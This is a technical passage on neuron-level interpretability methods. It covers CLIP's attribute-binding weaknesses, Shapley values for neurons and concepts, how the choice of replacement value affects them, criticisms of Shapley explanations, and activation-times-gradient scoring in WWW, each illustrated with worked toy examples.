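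CLIP's vectors nevertheless contained the information. A simple linear classifier trained only on image vectors identified the attribute of a given object with 95% to 99% accuracy, and one trained on text vectors did at least as well. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained one matrix to transform the text vectors, using swapped captions as wrong answers, and left CLIP unchanged. This raised the share of correct choices on one of the datasets from 50% to 94%. It also slightly lowered accuracy at classifying single objects, which matters for neuron labelling because most labels are single words.

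Lo (2026) explains in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* why ordinary training does so little to prevent this. A batch rarely contains both a caption and its swapped version, so a model can reject almost every wrong caption from its words alone. In Lo's analysis, ignoring which words belong together raises the average loss by at most $\pi\log2$ plus a very small term, where $\pi$ is the share of comparisons between captions with the same words. If that share is one in a million, the first term is about 0.0000007. The analysis compares each correct caption with only one wrong caption. CLIP's training uses thousands, but swapped versions are rare there too.

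Newer models still have the problem. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 models that, like CLIP, encode images and texts separately. They made about 22 edits to each of 80 generated scenes, changing one detail each time and updating the caption to match. A model passed only if it matched each image to its caption and each caption to its image, which would happen 16.7% of the time by chance. The best model, a version of SigLIP 2, passed 13.9% of the time.

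The models passed between 17% and 52% of the time when the edit changed one object's colour, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% of the time when it swapped the colours of two objects. The exception was DreamLIP, which was trained on several detailed captions per image and passed 18.6% of the time.

Delisle and Perona interpret the scores below chance as a preference for the wrong pairing. The models may simply give the same caption a higher score for both images, which fails every time even without a preference for wrong pairings. Either way, these models cannot reliably judge a label whose meaning depends on who has which property.

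This weakness hardly affects CLIP-Dissect with a list of single words, but it matters more for methods that use CLIP to choose between phrases. Testing a phrase with generated images may not solve the problem because, as Lo notes, some image generators process their prompts with the same kind of encoder. The generator could then produce a red dog with a white collar for either phrase, and the neuron's response would not show which phrase was right.

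## The Shapley value of a neuron or a concept

The Shapley value measures how much a neuron contributed to a prediction, which even a perfect label does not show. It averages the effect of adding the neuron over all the orders in which the neurons could be added, so it also applies to layers where neurons interact.

### The formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the payoff that a group $S$ achieves without the others. The value of player $i$ is

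$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the player's marginal contribution, the change in payoff when $i$ joins the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three players, player 1 comes after player 2 and before player 3 in one of the six orders, so player 1's contribution to the group $\{2\}$ has a weight of 1/6.

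No other way of dividing the payoff meets all four of these conditions:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the payoff with everyone and with no one.
- Symmetry: two players who always make the same marginal contribution get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the payoff gets 0.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two games.

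### Players, payoff and replacement

To apply the formula to a network, the analyst must choose which units are the players, what number is the payoff and what value a removed neuron takes. If the players are the neurons in the penultimate layer, the payoff is the "fish" score and removed neurons are set to zero, each neuron makes the same marginal contribution in every order. Its Shapley value is therefore its weight times its activation. For the angler's photograph, these values are the contributions calculated earlier, such as +0.2 for "water".

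A neuron's Shapley value depends on the choice of payoff, and even its sign can change. Suppose a network has only the classes "fish" and "shark", and a neuron adds 2 to the "fish" score and 3 to the "shark" score. If the payoff is the "fish" score, the neuron's value is +2. If the payoff is the probability of "fish", its value is negative, because softmax depends on the difference between the scores and the neuron raises "shark" more than "fish". The payoff can also be accuracy, but accuracy is measured over many images, so the neuron gets a single value for the whole dataset rather than one for each image.

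The replacement value also affects a neuron's contribution. The "water" neuron has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 0.1 × 2.0 = +0.2 if a removed neuron is set to zero. If a removed neuron is instead set to its average over the dataset, and that average is 2.5, the contribution is 0.1 × (2.0 − 2.5) = −0.05, because the neuron is less active on this photograph than usual.

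### Redundant neurons and neurons that need each other

Two small games show that the average can be the same whether either neuron is enough or both are needed. Each game has two neurons with activation 1, and removing a neuron sets its value to 0. In the first game, the output is $\min(1,a_1+a_2)$, which saturates, so either neuron alone is enough to reach the maximum. In the second, the output is the product $a_1a_2$, which requires both.

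| | $\min(1,a_1+a_2)$ | $a_1a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither neuron | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one neuron | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop when one neuron is missing | 0 | 1 |

In the saturating game, whichever neuron comes first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. In the product game, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each neuron comes first in half the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both games. However, removing a single neuron leaves the saturating output unchanged but reduces the product to zero.

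Any payoff is the sum of an odd part, $\tfrac12[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)]$, and an even part, $\tfrac12[v(S)+v(N\setminus S)]$, and only the odd part affects the Shapley values. The two games have the same Shapley values because they have the same odd part, which is −0.5 with no neurons, 0 with one and 0.5 with both. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property to save computation by fitting only the odd part.

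### Sampling orders

An exact calculation needs the payoff of every possible group. A layer of 2,048 neurons has $2^{2048}$ groups, a number with 617 digits. The usual solution is to sample orders at random:

1. Draw a random order of the neurons.
2. Start with every neuron replaced, restore them one at a time in that order, and record how much the payoff changes each time.
3. Repeat with new orders and average each neuron's changes.

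The averages are unbiased estimates of the Shapley values, and their error halves when the number of orders quadruples. In the two-neuron games, a neuron's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard error after 100 orders is 0.05. For 2,048 neurons, explaining one photograph with 100 orders takes about 205,000 runs of the network, or of the part after the chosen layer. Activation times gradient, which can be used instead, needs a single backward pass.

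### The filters that Inception-v3 depends on

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied order sampling to a whole network. The players were the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and the payoff was accuracy on random batches of 128 images. To remove a filter, they replaced its output with its mean output over the validation images. They included all layers at once because using only one layer's neurons as players would ignore interactions between layers.

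Truncation is the first of two shortcuts that made this computation feasible. The algorithm removes filters from the complete network in a random order, and once accuracy falls below a threshold, it counts the contributions of all remaining filters as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to ruin Inception-v3's accuracy, so the algorithm could skip about 90% of the evaluations. The resulting values therefore mostly reflect what a filter contributes to a nearly intact network.

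The second shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues sampling only filters whose interval contains the 100th-largest value. It stops when it can separate the top 100 filters from the rest. On a smaller network, this required 8.7% as many samples as plain order sampling, and the two methods' values had a rank correlation of 0.988. The computation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

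Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 left it at chance, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, about twice as many had to be removed to reduce accuracy as much. This is strong evidence that the Shapley ranking finds filters the network needs.

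It is weaker evidence about the other filters. By the efficiency property, the Shapley values sum to roughly the network's accuracy, so the average value is about 0.74/17,216, or 0.00004. The algorithm's error tolerance was 0.0001, which is larger than that average, so its guarantee covers only the leading filters.

Many of the top 100 filters are in early layers, where the example filters respond to simple properties such as white against black or vertical stripes against smooth surfaces. Damage to an early filter affects every later layer, so a high value doesn't mean that the filter detects anything specific to a class. To find class-specific filters, Ghorbani and Zou defined the payoff as the share of a class's images that the network recognises, and left out the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. One important filter for "zebra" responded to diagonal stripes. For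 "dumbbell", one responded to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells. Removing the top 20 filters for "carousel" cut accuracy on that class to 8%, compared with 40% when the filters were ranked by neuron conductance, though both figures come from only 25 test images.

Removing filters with negative values can improve a network. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that classifies faces by gender and removed the filters that most reduced its accuracy on a balanced set of faces. Accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same combination of sampling, truncation and bandit search to find the most important neurons in networks that learn a series of tasks.

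### How much a neuron contributes to detecting a concept

Neuron Shapley ranks filters without naming them. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, made a concept part of the payoff. For a concept such as "bird", they use gradients to find the positions in a layer that matter for birds. They then train a linear classifier $L_e$ to separate the activations at these positions from those for other concepts and for the background. A neuron's score measures how much it changes this classifier's output:

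$$\phi_{d,e}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\left|\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Bigl(L_e^{S_i\cup\{d\}}(r)-L_e^{S_i}(r)\Bigr)\right|.$$

Here $d$ is the neuron, $e$ is the concept and $R$ is the set of positions from all the images. Each $S_i$ is a random group of other neurons. The neurons in the superscript keep their values. Wang and colleagues replace the values of the rest with random ones and retrain the classifier.

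Unlike an ordinary Shapley value, HINT's score averages the absolute values of a neuron's contributions. A good bird neuron raises the output on birds and lowers it elsewhere. If it adds 0.2 at half the positions and subtracts 0.2 at the others, the plain average is 0, but HINT's score is 0.2. However, a neuron whose activity counts against "bird" can score as highly as one whose activity counts for it. The scores also no longer add up to the neurons' combined contribution.

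In a late layer of VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the network's training labels named only specific classes. Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier also responded to the wheels of cars. To test the scores, Wang and colleagues trained concept classifiers on 20 neurons and used them to locate objects in photographs. High-scoring neurons worked better than random neurons or those with large classifier weights.

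HINT therefore shows which neurons a bird detector would rely on. Wang and colleagues trained this detector themselves, so a neuron could carry information about birds, and score highly, even if the rest of the network did not use it.

### Concepts as the players

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, made concepts the players. In their method, ConceptSHAP, a concept is a direction in a layer's activation space, so it usually involves many neurons. The payoff is completeness, which measures how well a set of concepts is enough to recover the network's predictions. They keep only the concept scores of each input, train a small network to turn these back into activations, and pass the result through the rest of the original network. The completeness of a set $S$ is

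$$\eta(S)=\frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts in }S-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the original network}-\text{chance}}.$$

If the network is 90% accurate, chance is 50% and predictions from the concepts are 80% accurate, completeness $\eta$ is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. ConceptSHAP is the Shapley value of each concept with $\eta$ as the payoff.

Some concepts are informative only together. Suppose the output depends on whether an odd number of $m$ independent concepts are present, each with probability one half. Knowing all but one of them predicts the output no better than chance, so completeness is 0 until all $m$ are included. Each concept has a Shapley value of $1/m$, as in the product game. A method that assumes a linear relationship between each concept and the output could miss all of them.

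Yeh and colleagues' clearest example comes from text. They found four concepts in a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, with a joint completeness of 0.97. They also added phrases typical of each concept to the end of the test reviews. The average prediction was 0.516 before the change, where higher means more positive:

| Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with phrases added |
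|---|---|---|
| worst, awful | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| not, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, perfectly | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The concept with the highest ConceptSHAP value had only a moderate effect on the predictions. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with mildly negative reviews, which the "worst, awful" concept misses. A concept can therefore be important for recovering predictions without having the largest effect when added to an input. If the empty set has a completeness of 0, efficiency requires the four ConceptSHAP values to add up to 0.97. They add up to 0.90, so the published figures can't all come from one exact calculation.

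*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simplified case with one yes-or-no concept and two classes, completeness measures whether the concept is sufficient for a prediction. TCAV, an older method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept's direction, is closer to measuring whether the concept is necessary. For example, being a Persian cat is sufficient for being a cat, but not necessary.

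ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept adds to our ability to recover the network's predictions, averaged over the possible sets of other concepts we already know. It assigns this value to a direction in the layer, and dividing the value among the neurons that make up the direction would require another rule.

### Outputs with many values

The same runs of the network can measure a neuron's effect on many outputs, not just a single class score. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) use a whole image or a list of scores as the payoff and calculate the differences separately for each entry. They call the method Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis and the result a Shapley Mode. For an ImageNet classifier, one set of sampled orders would give each neuron 1,000 values, one per class.

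Their example with the most outputs is a face-generating network with 1,987 filters. They estimated each filter's contribution to every pixel of 32 faces, then grouped filters with similar patterns of contribution. Removing a group that contributed to teeth produced faces with closed lips. Removing the groups for both teeth and eyes left a dark shape where the eyes should have been.

They measured how individual experts affected accuracy in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each. Experts are subnetworks that process different pieces of text. The players were the 256 experts, and the payoffs were scores on nine tasks in arithmetic, language identification and factual knowledge. With 1,000 sampled orders of the experts, the analysis took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

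One expert in the first layer was important for all the tasks, and removing it lowered average accuracy from 87.8% by 16%. Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic values on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the model scored about 65%. Removing 70 experts with low values lowered accuracy by only 14%, about as much as removing a single expert with a high value. Removing the top 40 experts lowered it to zero. The values therefore also indicated which experts were important for problems that were not used to calculate them.

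### What replaces a removed neuron

Dixit and colleagues set a removed unit's output to zero, while Ghorbani and Zou used its mean. According to *OrdShap* (2025), payoff functions for explaining predictions differ mainly in how they replace what they remove. A replacement should represent the absence of information, but it may affect the network's output as evidence would.

*LCE* (Kong, Gong and Wang, 2024) shows how the choice of replacement pixels can distort Shapley values in a classifier of breast ultrasound images. The players were segments of the image, and removed segments were usually replaced with black pixels. Benign tumours look dark on ultrasound, and the network classified a completely black image as benign with 96% probability. If it gives the original image a 98% probability of being benign, the Shapley values of all the segments add up to only 0.02. A segment that shows the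 tumour would then seem almost irrelevant. Kong and colleagues instead used random pixels with the dataset's mean and variance. Random pixels may also introduce bias, which the analyst can check by giving the network an image made only of them.

For neurons, zero can be just as misleading. If a neuron is active when an object is missing, like those that Hesse and colleagues found, setting it to zero may tell the later layers that the object is present. The mean keeps the layer's overall signal at its usual level, but it can be a value that the neuron rarely takes. It also changes the results of the two-neuron games. Suppose each neuron averages 0.5 over the dataset:

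| | $\min(1,a_1+a_2)$ | $a_1a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither neuron | 1 | 0.25 |
| Output with one neuron | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each neuron | 0 | 0.375 |

With zero as the replacement, all the values were 0.5. With the mean, two average activations already saturate the first output, so neither neuron gets any credit. Both results are correct, but an importance score is incomplete without its replacement value, because that value determines whether the image is compared with a case where the neurons are inactive or one where they are at their average activation.

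### Objections to Shapley values as importance measures

Most published criticism of Shapley values concerns input features, but much of it applies to neurons too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that replacing some features independently of the others creates impossible inputs. If one feature is always the product of two others, changing it alone breaks that relationship. The Shapley values then depend partly on how the model behaves on data it was never trained for. Likewise, replacing the activations of half the neurons in a layer can produce a combination that no image would cause.

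One response is to replace the missing features with values that are plausible given the remaining ones. This avoids impossible inputs, but it requires a model of how all the features are related. It can also credit a feature the network doesn't use just because that feature is correlated with one the network does use. Kumar and colleagues regard the choice between the two approaches as a catch-22.

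They also show that adding a copy of a feature changes the values of the others. Suppose an output needs both neurons A and B, so each gets 0.5. If we add a neuron C that can fully replace B, A gets 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. The output on the image hasn't changed, but A seems more important and B much less. So when several neurons in a network have the same label, an important concept can be spread over neurons that each look minor.

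One proposed remedy averages only over orders that place causes before their effects. If C merely copies B, only the orders with B before C count, and C gets 0. But A still gets 2/3 and B only 1/3, so the copy continues to affect the other values. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends on how much the analyst knows about the causes. A network's wiring shows which neurons feed into which, but it gives no order for two duplicates in the same layer.

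Another objection is that additivity, the axiom that makes the Shapley value unique, is less intuitive than the others. When a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share whatever its size. If two such features have values 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets 0.5. A positive Shapley value also does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. For $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$ with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the feature's Shapley value at $x=1$ is +2, but the output is already at its maximum.

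*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) began a more radical line of criticism, with examples in which irrelevant features score higher than relevant ones. A simple case appears in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model has two features, each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on whether the second is 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), the payoff is the average output when the model's known features are fixed and the others vary:

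| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding the first feature changes the average by +0.25 if it is added before the second and by −0.25 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature's Shapley value is 0.25. Yet as long as the first feature stays at 1, changing the second makes no difference to the output. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for continuous functions.

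Defenders could reply that Shapley values and this kind of relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply because a feature that is crucial to a prediction can get a value of 0, which people take to mean that it has no importance. The example doesn't violate the dummy axiom, which requires a feature without influence to get 0 but allows a feature with influence to get 0 too. Here the value is 0 because two opposite effects cancel. The example is a good reason not to treat a value of 0 as proof of irrelevance, but it doesn't show that the Shapley value is wrong as an average.

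The critics have changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) blamed including groups of features that should not count, and called Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) trace the problem solely to the payoff function. The proposed replacement is a payoff of 1 if fixing a group of features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the first feature then gets 1 and the second gets 0.

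This change can greatly affect the rankings. When Létoffé and colleagues compared rankings from the old and new payoffs on images of handwritten digits, the most important pixels had almost no overlap. The comparison does not establish which ranking is more useful. The new payoff also ignores the size of any change in the output, and for complex models the method checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs.

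The Shapley value also doesn't distinguish redundant neurons from neurons that only have an effect together. If the two neurons in the earlier games can only be 0 or 1, fixing either one at 1 is enough to make the saturating output 1, while the product is 1 only if both are. Each neuron still gets 0.5 in both games. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by measuring the pair's interaction, $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$, which is −1 for the saturating output and +1 for the product. Dixit and colleagues note that individual contributions can't reveal redundancy and that their method can be extended to pairs. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, this would mean estimating about 2.1 million interactions.

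## Activation times gradient as a substitute for the Shapley value

WWW ranks neurons by a score that Ahn and colleagues call the Shapley value, although calculating it involves no groups or orders of neurons. For a neuron $k$ with activation $a_k$ on image $x$, the score is

$$w_k(x)=\left|a_k\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_k}\right|,$$

where $f$ is the network's output for the predicted class. The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. Multiplying it by the activation gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the activation fell to zero, assuming the rate stays the same all the way down. If the activation is 1.5 and the rate is 0.8, the estimate is 1.2. A single backward pass through the network gives the rates for every neuron in the layer.

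### How the formula got its name

Ahn and colleagues took the activation times gradient formula from *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021). Khakzar and colleagues wanted to find the neurons that matter most for a network's response to one image. They use the formula to approximate the effect of removing a single neuron, which they call its marginal contribution. They treat the Shapley value as a separate quantity and approximate it with integrated gradients, which takes 50 passes instead of one.

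*LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023), a method for detecting images unlike the training data, kept the formula for the marginal contribution but renamed the result the Shapley value. (It is unrelated to LINE, the labelling method.) WWW uses the same formula and name, but also describes the score as a Taylor approximation, meaning one based on derivatives.

All three papers equate the true effect of removing a neuron with the first-order estimate. The two are equal if the output changes at a constant rate as the activation falls to zero, but in general they differ.

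### Where the substitute is exact

In the penultimate layer, the gradient of a class score with respect to neuron $k$ is the weight $W_{ck}$. Activation times gradient is therefore $W_{ck}a_k$, the neuron's Shapley value when zero is the replacement. Only the absolute value separates WWW's score from the Shapley value here. On the angler's photograph, it makes this difference:

| Neuron's label | Shapley value | WWW's score |
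|---|---|---|
| fin | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| hand | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| water | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | +0.5 | 2.3 |

"Hand" is the strongest evidence against the prediction "fish", but it ranks second in WWW's list, so a reader would probably take it as a reason for the prediction. The Shapley values add up to the three neurons' combined contribution of +0.5, whereas the sum of 2.3 does not correspond to any change in the score.

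Taking the absolute value makes sense if the aim is to find the neurons whose removal would change the output most in either direction. It is less suitable for explaining why a network chose a class. Keeping the sign would take no extra computation, because the product of activation and gradient already has one.

The substitute also gives a score of 0 to every inactive neuron. Khakzar and colleagues defend zero as the replacement value because few neurons are active at once in ReLU networks. They interpret an active neuron as the presence of a feature and an inactive one as its absence. They argue that zero is a better baseline for neurons than black is for pixels, since a black pixel can itself be evidence.

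However, a neuron's inactivity can also be evidence. If the "hand" neuron is inactive on a photograph of a fish in a tank, the "fish" score is higher than it would be at the neuron's average activation, but WWW gives the neuron a score of 0.

### Saturation and interaction

The substitute fails when a neuron's effect depends on the other neurons. In both the saturating and product games from the previous section, each neuron has a Shapley value of 0.5, but the gradients differ between the games. With both activations at 1, the saturating output $\min(1,a_1+a_2)$ is past its limit, so a small change in either activation has no effect and both gradients are 0. In the product $a_1a_2$, each gradient equals the other neuron's activation, which is 1.

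The table adds a third case, a saturating output with unequal activations. Each cell gives the values for the first and second neuron:

| | Saturating, activations 1 and 1 | Product, activations 1 and 1 | Saturating, activations 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Drop when the neuron is removed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 |
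| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |

In the first two games, activation times gradient correctly gives the effect of removing one neuron, but this effect is not the Shapley value. The scores add up to 0 in one game and 2 in the other, although the output is 1 in both. In the third case, activation times gradient gets even the effect of removal wrong. Removing the first neuron would halve the output, but the gradient is 0 because the output only starts to fall after the activation has dropped by half.

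Integrated gradients avoids much of this problem by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. It scales all the activations in the layer from zero up to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k=a_k\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\alpha a_1,\dots,\alpha a_n)}{\partial a_k}\,d\alpha.$$

In the saturating game with equal activations, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. In the product game, the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1, which also averages 0.5. The values from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with the whole layer at zero. They can differ from the Shapley values, as the third case shows, because the method increases all the neurons together rather than adding them one at a time.

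*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes a related score for paths through a network, which also accumulates gradients. In linear networks, the score equals the effect of replacing the activations along a path. In the paper's nonlinear toy model, it equals the Shapley values, but the effect of replacing one path while leaving the rest of the network unchanged does not. The toy model does not show how often the score matches Shapley values in real networks.

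### Earlier layers

Before the penultimate layer, a neuron affects the class score through further layers, where a single ReLU can make the substitute fail. Suppose a later unit that detects fish computes $\max(0,a_1-a_2)$, where $a_1=1$ is the activation of a "fin" neuron and $a_2=1.2$ is the activation of a "hand" neuron. Small changes in either activation leave the output at 0, so both neurons get a score of 0. Yet removing the "hand" neuron would raise the output to 1, and the Shapley values are +0.5 for "fin" and −0.5 for "hand". WWW's ranking would therefore omit the "hand" neuron, even though it completely blocks the fish detector.

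A measurement by Khakzar and colleagues is consistent with larger errors in earlier layers. They selected the most important neurons of a VGG-16 network for each of 1,000 ImageNet images, once with activation times gradient and once with integrated gradients. The two selections differed mostly in the earlier layers and overlapped more towards the final ones. Both methods approximate the Shapley value, so the overlap between them doesn't measure either method's error.

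Approximate scores can still identify a useful group of neurons. Khakzar and colleagues kept the highest-scoring neurons, held the others at their current values, and used the gradient through the kept neurons to find important pixels. They then removed these pixels from the images and retrained the network, since its accuracy should fall if the pixels mattered. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of birds, this worked much better than applying the same two formulas directly to pixels, and both formulas did about as well as Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method. This supports using activation times gradient to select many neurons together, but is weaker support for the exact order of the first few, which WWW shows its readers.

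### Scores and probabilities

Even in the penultimate layer, the substitute is exact only for class scores, not for the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Suppose there are two classes and two neurons, each of which adds 3 to the difference between the "fish" score and the other score. The total difference is 6, which gives "fish" a probability of 99.8%. With neither neuron, the probability would be 50%. The three ways of measuring one neuron's importance then give:

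| Measure | Change in the probability of "fish" |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.007 |
| Removing the neuron | 0.045 |
| Shapley value | 0.249 |

When the network is confident, the probability is near its maximum, so its gradient is tiny and every neuron appears less important. This also affects averages over many images, because an image with an uncertain prediction can count far more than one with a confident prediction. For the same weights, the gradient is about 100 times as large at a probability of 50% as at 99.8%.

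*LINe* defines $f$ as the class scores before softmax, so its values in the penultimate layer are exact apart from the sign. The WWW paper describes $f$ only as the target model. It cites *LINe* for its class averages, which suggests that it also uses class scores, but its formula would work equally well if $f$ were a probability.

### From importance scores to heatmaps

WWW uses the scores to explain each prediction in two ways. The sample explanation ranks neurons by their scores on the image itself. The class explanation ranks them by average scores that Ahn and colleagues compute in advance over images of the predicted class. WWW takes the top neurons from each ranking and attaches the labels already assigned to them.

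If $f$ is the class score, the gradient at a penultimate neuron is its weight for that class, so the class ranking can be computed without gradients. ReLU activations are never negative, so a neuron's average score is the absolute value of its weight times its average activation on the class. A neuron can therefore rank high for "fish" because it often lowers the "fish" score. This could happen with a neuron that responds to hands, if many of the training photographs of fish also show hands.

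To show where the important neurons responded, WWW adds up their activation maps, weighted by importance:

$$M(x,p)=\sum_{k\in T}w_k\,A_k(x,p),$$

where $T$ is the set of top neurons and $p$ is a position on the image. In this sum, a neuron's activation counts twice, once in the map and once in the weight $w_k$. On the angler's photograph, the average heatmap values are 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 for "fin", 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 for "hand" and 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 for "water". The "hand" neuron thus supplies 42% of the heatmap's total, and the heatmap highlights the hand as if it supported the prediction.

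Multiplying each map by its signed weight $W_{ck}$ would avoid both problems. If the sum includes every neuron, the average of the summed map over all positions is exactly the class score minus the constant $b_c$. Outside the linear case, one could use actual Shapley values. In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) treat the activation maps as players and weight them by their Shapley values to make a heatmap. They estimate these values by sampling orderings of the maps, and conclude that the error is negligible with enough samples.

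### The tench and the misclassified image

The main example in the WWW paper is a photograph of a tench that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. Neuron 30, which WWW labels "tench", ranks first in both the class explanation and the image explanation. Neuron 1246 ranks third for the class and second for the image, while neuron 1480 ranks third for the image but does not appear in the class explanation. The two heatmaps are still very similar.

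In another example, the model misclassifies an image whose sample heatmap has a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to the heatmap for the predicted class, compared with 0.47 for the true class. Ahn and colleagues interpret the low similarity to the predicted class as a possible warning of error. In practice, the warning can't directly use the similarity to the true class, because that class is unknown. The supplement has two more mistakes with the same pattern, but selected examples cannot show how common it is.

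Similar heatmaps don't imply that the same neurons were important. Suppose an image's top neurons are "fin" (1.2) and "hand" (0.9), while the top neurons for its class are "fin" (1.0) and "scales" (0.8). If the three activation maps are equally strong and do not overlap, the heatmaps have a cosine similarity of 0.62. If the "hand" and "scales" neurons respond at the same positions, the similarity rises to almost 1. This could easily happen when a hand is holding a fish and each map has only 49 positions.

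### Heatmap similarity as a warning of error

Ahn and colleagues tested the warning on the ImageNet validation set with ResNet-50. They compared it with the maximum softmax probability, which marks low-probability predictions as doubtful. Heatmap similarity separated correct predictions from mistakes with an AUROC of 0.903, against 0.808 for maximum probability. This means that heatmap similarity misorders a random pair of one correct and one mistaken prediction about 10% of the time, and maximum probability about 19%. In a second test, they rejected the most doubtful predictions first, and heatmap similarity also caught more mistakes.

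The lead is large, and the validation set has 50,000 images, so chance is unlikely to explain it. This is good evidence that heatmap similarity helps detect errors in this network. However, the comparison covers only one network and one simple alternative. It also doesn't test whether the heatmaps are necessary, since comparing an image's 2,048 activations directly with their averages for the predicted class might work just as well.

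The AUROC calculation does not use the neurons' labels, so the result is not evidence for them. Shuffling the labels at random would leave the AUROC unchanged. The result is only indirect evidence for the importance scores, because a score can help detect unusual images without correctly measuring each neuron's contribution.

*LINe* provides similar indirect evidence. It keeps only the neurons and weights that contribute most, on average, to the predicted class, and it limits very high activations. It was tested on distinguishing CIFAR-100 test images from images in six other datasets. When set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, it wrongly accepted 35.7% of the others. The best competing method, which also limits activations and keeps selected weights, wrongly accepted 49.6%. Limiting activations therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, but *LINe* also removes neurons, so this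 comparison does not show how much its importance formula contributed.

### Masking channels in order

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, measure the importance of a concept rather than of a single neuron. They train a small additional network to convert the classifier's activations into CLIP's image vector, so that its output can be compared with any word. A concept's contribution to a prediction is then calculated in four steps:

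1. Compute the similarity between the converted vector and the word, and take its gradient with respect to each channel.
2. Multiply each channel's average activation by this gradient, and keep the channels with the highest results, for example the top 20.
3. Mask these channels one at a time, starting with the highest, and record the probability of the predicted class after each step.
4. Plot the fall in probability and measure the area under the curve.

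This method also uses activation times gradient, but only to choose and order the channels for a word. It measures contribution by changing the activations, so it can capture effects that a gradient misses. If both neurons in the saturating game belong to the same concept and masking sets them to zero, the output is unchanged after the first step and 1 lower after the second, so the average drop is 0.5. In the product game, the output is 1 lower after the first step and stays there, so the average drop is 1. The method thus detects redundant neurons and distinguishes them from neurons that affect the output only together.

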